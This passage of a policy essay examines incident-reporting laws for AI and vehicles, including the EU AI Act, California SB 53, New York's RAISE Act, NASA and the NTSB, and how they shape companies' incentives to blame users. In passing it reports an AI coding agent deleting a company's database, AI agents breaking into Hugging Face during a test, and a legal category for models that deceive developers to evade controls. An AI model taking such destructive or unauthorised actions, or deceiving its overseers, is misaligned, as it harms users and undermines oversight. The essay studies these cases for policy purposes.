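It is hard to say when Article 73 starts to apply. Most of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so formally it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the amendment became law, counted incident reporting among the delayed rules, and in practice it probably is delayed.

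Products already on sale get a longer reprieve. The Act will mostly not apply to a high-risk system that reached the market before the new dates unless its design changes significantly, and further copies of the same model share the exemption. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 could stay outside Article 73 for years. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

Article 73 won't cover a Tesla crash even when it is fully in effect, because cars have their own safety legislation. It will require makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. It also wouldn't cover a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database if, as is normally the case, the agent didn't count as high-risk.

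Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for a root cause analysis covering the inputs to the model and any failure of its safeguards. This comes closest to a direct inquiry into cause, and it covers the company's part as well as the user's. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

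Allmendinger and colleagues point out that none of these reports goes to the public. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office powers over companies that build both a model and the system running on it. The office can order them to keep data and explain their systems, and can fine them for misleading answers. If it finds a breach, it must publish the decision and name the company. The public would learn about an incident from the office mainly when the company had broken the Act, and such cases are a small and unrepresentative share of failures.

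### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

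The reporting form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the cause, so a developer could explain the cause in its statement or leave it out. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

Few failures will qualify, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to test hacking, not deception.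 Whether the incident was reportable would therefore depend on how OpenAI classified its own test and judged the resulting risk.

Another clause comes closer to regulating how developers assign blame. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It isn't limited to official reports, so it could apply to a press statement after an accident. However, it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it would be hard to prosecute a developer for a selective account in which every sentence is true.

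New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has, so putting off a conclusion is risky. If a law like this had covered the Hugging Face break-in, investigators could have asked whether the alert of 5 July was already enough for a reasonable belief.

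New York also planned for developers that can't know what caused a failure. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its own knowledge. Her statement is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that can officially report that it doesn't know the cause has one less reason to guess, and its guesses are likely to favour itself.

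| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2026 formally, but probably not in practice before December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 for infrastructure | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | National authorities, which notify the Commission | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
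| What the public sees | No incident reports | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2028 |

California's reports are exempt from public-records requests, but officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's reports are also confidential, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

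### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports.

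A pilot, controller or mechanic who files a report with NASA puts their name on a detachable strip so that analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then send the strip back, remove identifying details and add the account to a public database. The FAA's rules bar it from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime.

People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it but won't impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. This gives people a reason to report a mistake promptly even when they think nobody noticed.

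The nearest AI equivalent of the United crew's escape may be the case of a customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume eleven days before PocketOS lost its database. The customer's warning was public, but it was posted in one company's support forum. A shared reporting system could have brought it to the attention of companies that build coding agents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim draw on nine examples from safety-critical industries to examine whether a regulator or some other government agency should receive the reports, when reporting should be mandatory, and how to handle near misses. They don't recommend one design for every purpose.

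NASA's model could only partly correct biased accounts. It protects individuals but not their employers, so it could help an engineer admit to a wrong setting, but the company would still gain as much by blaming a customer. It offers no immunity after an accident, which is when public blame matters most. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve because only a few companies train the largest models. For example, removing names from a report about an agent that attacked Hugging Face would not hide who made the agent.

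### The NTSB's party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, depends on the companies involved but restricts what they can say. It invites manufacturers, operators and others to become parties to an investigation if they can supply technical expertise. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The parties help collect and interpret the facts, and can propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. During the investigation, parties must not release information from it without the NTSB's approval. American law also bars the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation somewhat safer for companies.

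In 2018, Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. On 23 March, a Model X on Autopilot had hit a highway barrier, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Within days, Tesla announced that Autopilot had been on and that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive. In April, it said "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that he had not been paying attention, despite multiple warnings. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party on 12 April for releasing information that the board had not vetted. Tesla replied that it had chosen to withdraw because it would not stay silent about Autopilot for a year or more, and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety.

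Later evidence shows why the rule exists. The NTSB's preliminary report found that the warnings to put hands on the wheel came more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car sped up in its last three seconds. In its final report in February 2020, the board found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers. Tesla was right that Huang was inattentive, but it had left out the steering error and the timing of the warnings, and both omissions helped the company. Its version had been public for nearly two years before the board could give the full explanation.

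The party system didn't prevent this, because its main penalty is exclusion. Tesla lost its access to the investigation, but the NTSB could still demand its data, and Tesla was now free to comment. Exclusion probably matters more to an aircraft manufacturer that expects to work with the NTSB for decades. After Boeing discussed the possible causes of a door plug blowout with reporters in June 2024, the NTSB cut off its access to investigative information but let it remain a party.

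There is also an objection to letting companies take part in investigations at all. A 1999 RAND study of the NTSB warned that parties facing large damages claims have a conflict of interest, and recommended that the board use more outside experts. Victims' lawyers are excluded from the investigation, while the manufacturer's engineers examine the wreckage.

### What would make candour cheaper

In the simple cost model, when the product is at fault, admitting it costs the company $60 million ($20 million in liability and $40 million in lost sales). Blaming the user costs 7 + 100p million dollars, where p is the chance of being contradicted. A reporting rule has to change these costs. A rule that requires logs raises p from 0.3 to 0.7, while one that protects candid reports cuts the liability that follows an admission from $20 million to $5 million.

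| Rule | Cost of admitting fault | Cost of blaming the user | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (p = 0.3) | 60 | 37 | Blame the user |
| Required logs (p = 0.7) | 60 | 77 | Admit fault |
| Protection only (p = 0.3) | 45 | 37 | Blame the user |
| Both (p = 0.7) | 45 | 77 | Admit fault |

With these figures, logs alone make admission cheaper than blaming the user, but protection alone does not. Protection lowers the threshold of p above which admission is cheaper, from 0.53 to 0.38, so it matters when the evidence is middling. At p = 0.45, blaming the user costs 52, while admission costs 60 without protection and 45 with it.

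Protection on this scale would, however, reduce compensation for victims, which makes up most liability after an accident. NASA's immunity covers penalties from the regulator but leaves victims free to sue. If penalties made up only 2 of the 20 in liability, removing them would lower the threshold only from 0.53 to 0.51.

The model also assumes that a company loses 100 if its account is contradicted, mostly through damages and lost trust. If only a regulator sees the logs, the company may avoid both losses. California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If a company risked only that penalty by blaming the user, it would expect to pay at most 8, compared with 60 for telling the truth, even if the regulator was certain to catch it. A confidential report can help officials fix a danger, but it does little to correct what the company tells everyone else.

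### Triggers that ignore fault

A reporting duty works best against biased attribution if the company can't avoid it by blaming someone else. The federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles meets this condition by basing the duty on whether the system was on and how bad the outcome was. Article 73 could do the same if the final guidance dropped the exclusion for users' errors. The provider could still argue that the user was to blame, but it would have to do so in a report that an official could question.

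Regulators worry about receiving too many reports. The European Commission defends its narrow reading of fundamental-rights incidents by saying that a broader one could produce many reports that need no action. Critics also complain about cost. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency proposed making operators of critical infrastructure report serious hacks within 72 hours. It expected the rule to produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost $2.6 billion, with companies paying a little over half. Industry groups objected that the proposal covered too many companies and too many minor incidents.

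A fault-neutral trigger can still be narrow. Regulators can limit the number of reports by setting a high threshold for harm, as California has, or by asking for a short form first. A threshold for harm also leaves less to the company's judgment, because the number of people hospitalized is easier to establish than who was at fault. Some thresholds are still open to argument, such as "serious harm" in the EU law, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies assessing such thresholds uniformly as a key difficulty.

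### Separate reports from provider and deployer

Companies that used the same system but have different interests can check each other's accounts. If PocketOS, Cursor and Railway had each filed a report on the deletion, it would have been hard for all three to avoid saying whether anyone had approved the command. Agreement among the reports would be fairly good evidence of what happened, and an investigator could use any disagreement to decide which record to request.

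European law partly provides for this. Deployers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but they must inform the provider first, within 24 hours under the draft guidance. This gives the two a chance to align their accounts. The duty is also in the postponed part of the Act. It would be better if both reported to the authorities before discussing the incident with each other, although the provider would still need an immediate warning if the danger was continuing.

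American regulators have dropped most duplicate crash reports, which they found confusing and of little use. This is a fair objection to requiring reports from both the supplier and the deployer. A small deployer may also know almost nothing about the software it bought, so its report would repeat what the supplier told it. Giving both reports the same incident number would prevent double counting, and a deployer could be asked only for what it can see: its settings, the instructions it gave and what happened next.

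### Logs before explanations

A company that must submit its evidence before it settles on an explanation has less chance to choose evidence that fits that explanation. The first report could contain the sequence of events, the versions and settings in use, the permissions each person or system had, and the logs. An explanation of the cause would follow weeks later.

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan work out what this would require for AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They distinguish causes in the system itself, causes in its surroundings (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and errors in how the agent understood or carried out its task. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent could use. Public incident databases rarely contain any of this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal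 and Chan propose that companies include some of it in reports and keep the rest for investigators.

The missing crash data in *Benavides* and Cruise's incomplete written reports both support requiring companies to submit evidence first. Article 73 partly meets this need because it bars the provider from altering the system without notice, and the draft guidance treats overwriting data or modifying log files as possible alterations. But Article 73 doesn't require the provider to submit the logs with its report.

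Companies have good reasons to resist handing over everything, since chat logs can contain intimate details about users, and an agent's logs may reveal passwords or show other attackers how to repeat a break-in. As a partial solution, the company could keep the log and file only its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents. If anyone later changed the log, the hash would no longer match. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents and takes very little computation to produce. But it can't show whether the company removed something before computing it, so the deadline for filing it would have to be short.

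A harder problem is that the companies with the most careful records would expose themselves most. A company could respond by recording less, just as a carmaker that receives no airbag data has fewer crashes to report. Rules that require companies to submit logs must therefore also require them to create logs. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, but that requirement is also in the postponed chapter.

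### The company's own promises

A report on a failure could also include what the company had told customers about the task that went wrong. Amazon's report on the Kiro outage would then have included both its promises about unattended work and its warnings to users. An official could then judge whether an engineer who didn't check a command had ignored Amazon's advice or followed it.

None of the three laws requires this. The draft European guidance does count it as a malfunction when a system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation, but that documentation is usually more modest than the advertising. California's frontier developers must publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which investigators could compare with a later claim of misuse.

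The weakness of the idea is that a company's statements may not be relevant to a particular failure. The driver in *Benavides* did not think Elon Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, and a company could fairly object that an old advertisement doesn't explain why one customer made one mistake. The company could also send the official too many brochures to review. Asking only for the product's name and statements about the specific function from the year before the failure would limit both problems. The attachment would be evidence of what users in general could have believed, but showing that a particular user believed it would still require separate proof.

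### Publishing the narratives

Publication lets customers, reporters and rival companies test a company's explanation, and the company loses sales and trust if they contradict it. Some evidence suggests that publication changes conduct. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after their owners had to include safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' accuracy after an independent audit made the gaps public. The mine records were already available elsewhere, so showing them to investors seems to have had an effect by itself. Neither study measured whether companies became more honest about causes. Other researchers have proposed that companies report AI incidents in their current filings to the SEC.

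Security and trade secrets are the usual objections. A precise description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape before others have fixed the flaw, but this justifies a delay more than permanent secrecy. Trade secrets justify removing some details. California's law has a sensible rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. Developers can redact what is necessary, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. New York adopted almost the same wording, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* page. Neither state extends the rule to incident reports, which stay fully confidential. If they did, a company that redacted nearly every narrative would at least have to justify it publicly.

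A company might also write less candidly for the public than for a regulator. Splitting the report would help. The facts and the stated cause could become public after a set period, while staff interviews and near-miss reports stay confidential, as they do at NASA.

### Investigators who choose their own questions

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in to one week. A public investigator could have asked for the records from May and June and questioned the managers who let the tests continue.

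Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office will be able to inspect the premises of companies it supervises, copy their records, ask their staff for explanations and appoint independent experts. It will use these powers to find breaches of the AI Act, though, and people answer more cautiously when a fine may follow. The NTSB can't fine anyone for a crash, and it looks for every cause that contributed, including mistakes by regulators.

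Investigations of that quality are slow and expensive. The one into Huang's death took 23 months, and Tesla updated its software repeatedly during that time. AI products can change in weeks, so an agency would have to publish facts early and its conclusions later. It could investigate only a few failures. Cases in which someone died, or in which the provider and deployer gave incompatible accounts, would be good choices.

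Such an agency might also want to restrict public comment, as the NTSB does. In the United States, a general ban on companies discussing their own accidents would probably violate their right to free speech. The NTSB's party system avoids this problem because companies accept the restriction in exchange for access to the investigation. An AI company that already holds all the logs would gain less from that access than an airline that needs the investigators to recover a flight recorder.

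### Protection for early reports and for whistleblowers

Lawyers often advise companies to admit nothing after an accident, so even a company that wants to be candid may hesitate. The best evidence that candor need not lead to more lawsuits comes from hospitals. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for some of that period, so the policy may not explain the whole decline, but it plainly didn't cause the flood of lawsuits that hospitals feared.

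The safest rule would protect AI companies only from regulatory penalties, and only if their reports are early and complete. A company would lose this protection if the logs later contradicted its report. Otherwise, a quick but misleading account would earn the same reward as an honest one. Critics could still object that the rule excuses negligence, so, like NASA's immunity, the protection should not cover deliberate violations or repeat offenders. It also should not limit victims' claims.

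Whistleblowers raise p without the company's cooperation. California's law forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or their own managers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it protects only employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken this law. The Amazon employees who told the Financial Times about Kiro would not have qualified, because they spoke to a newspaper about a failed billing tool.

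A broader law could protect any employee who tells a regulator that the company's official explanation of an incident is materially false. Companies would worry that employees might leak trade secrets, or make reports based on a grudge or incomplete information. Protecting only disclosures to regulators would address most of the concern about leaks. Logs would help with unreliable reports, because regulators could use them to check an employee's account as easily as the company's.

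### Limits on marketing terms

Britain plans to regulate how vehicles are marketed before anything goes wrong. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain words for vehicles the government has approved as self-driving. *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation by the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), proposed reserving "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless", "automated driving" and "autonomous driving". "Automated" and "autonomous" would be restricted only when they describe a whole vehicle, so "autonomous emergency braking" would remain legal. A second offence covers marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, whatever words it uses. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, and managers can be personally liable.

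According to the consultation, a company that uses a reserved term commits the offence even if it adds a disclaimer that the system works "under human supervision". Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would presumably be illegal on an unapproved car. Even a true statement that the maker has applied for approval could be an offence in a television advertisement, because viewers may remember the association and forget the details. In the Ipsos survey, adding "Supervised" hardly changed what people believed about attention and responsibility, which is evidence for this strict approach.

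Warnings in manuals don't seem to have worked either. The consultation reports that 53% of British car owners surveyed in 2018 thought they could already buy a self-driving car, and 52% thought so in 2022. China has already told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, after a Xiaomi car using it crashed in March 2025 and killed three students. Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro".

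The British proposal has gaps. Its list doesn't include "Autopilot", though the consultation asked for views on brand names and the broader offence could still cover the term. Neither offence applies to what developers tell investors, although drivers may read the same remarks in the news. The government accepts that a long list could also catch harmless phrases, such as "self-drive van hire", and provides a defence for them.

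Such limits may do more to prevent crashes than to correct explanations of them. In one example from the cost model, boastful advertising raised the cost of admitting a fault from 60 to 80 and p from 0.4 to 0.6. A ban would reverse both changes, but blaming the user would save the company 13 either way (80 − 67 with the advertising, 60 − 47 without it). Fewer drivers would look away from the road under a ban, but after a failure the company would have just as much reason to blame those who did.
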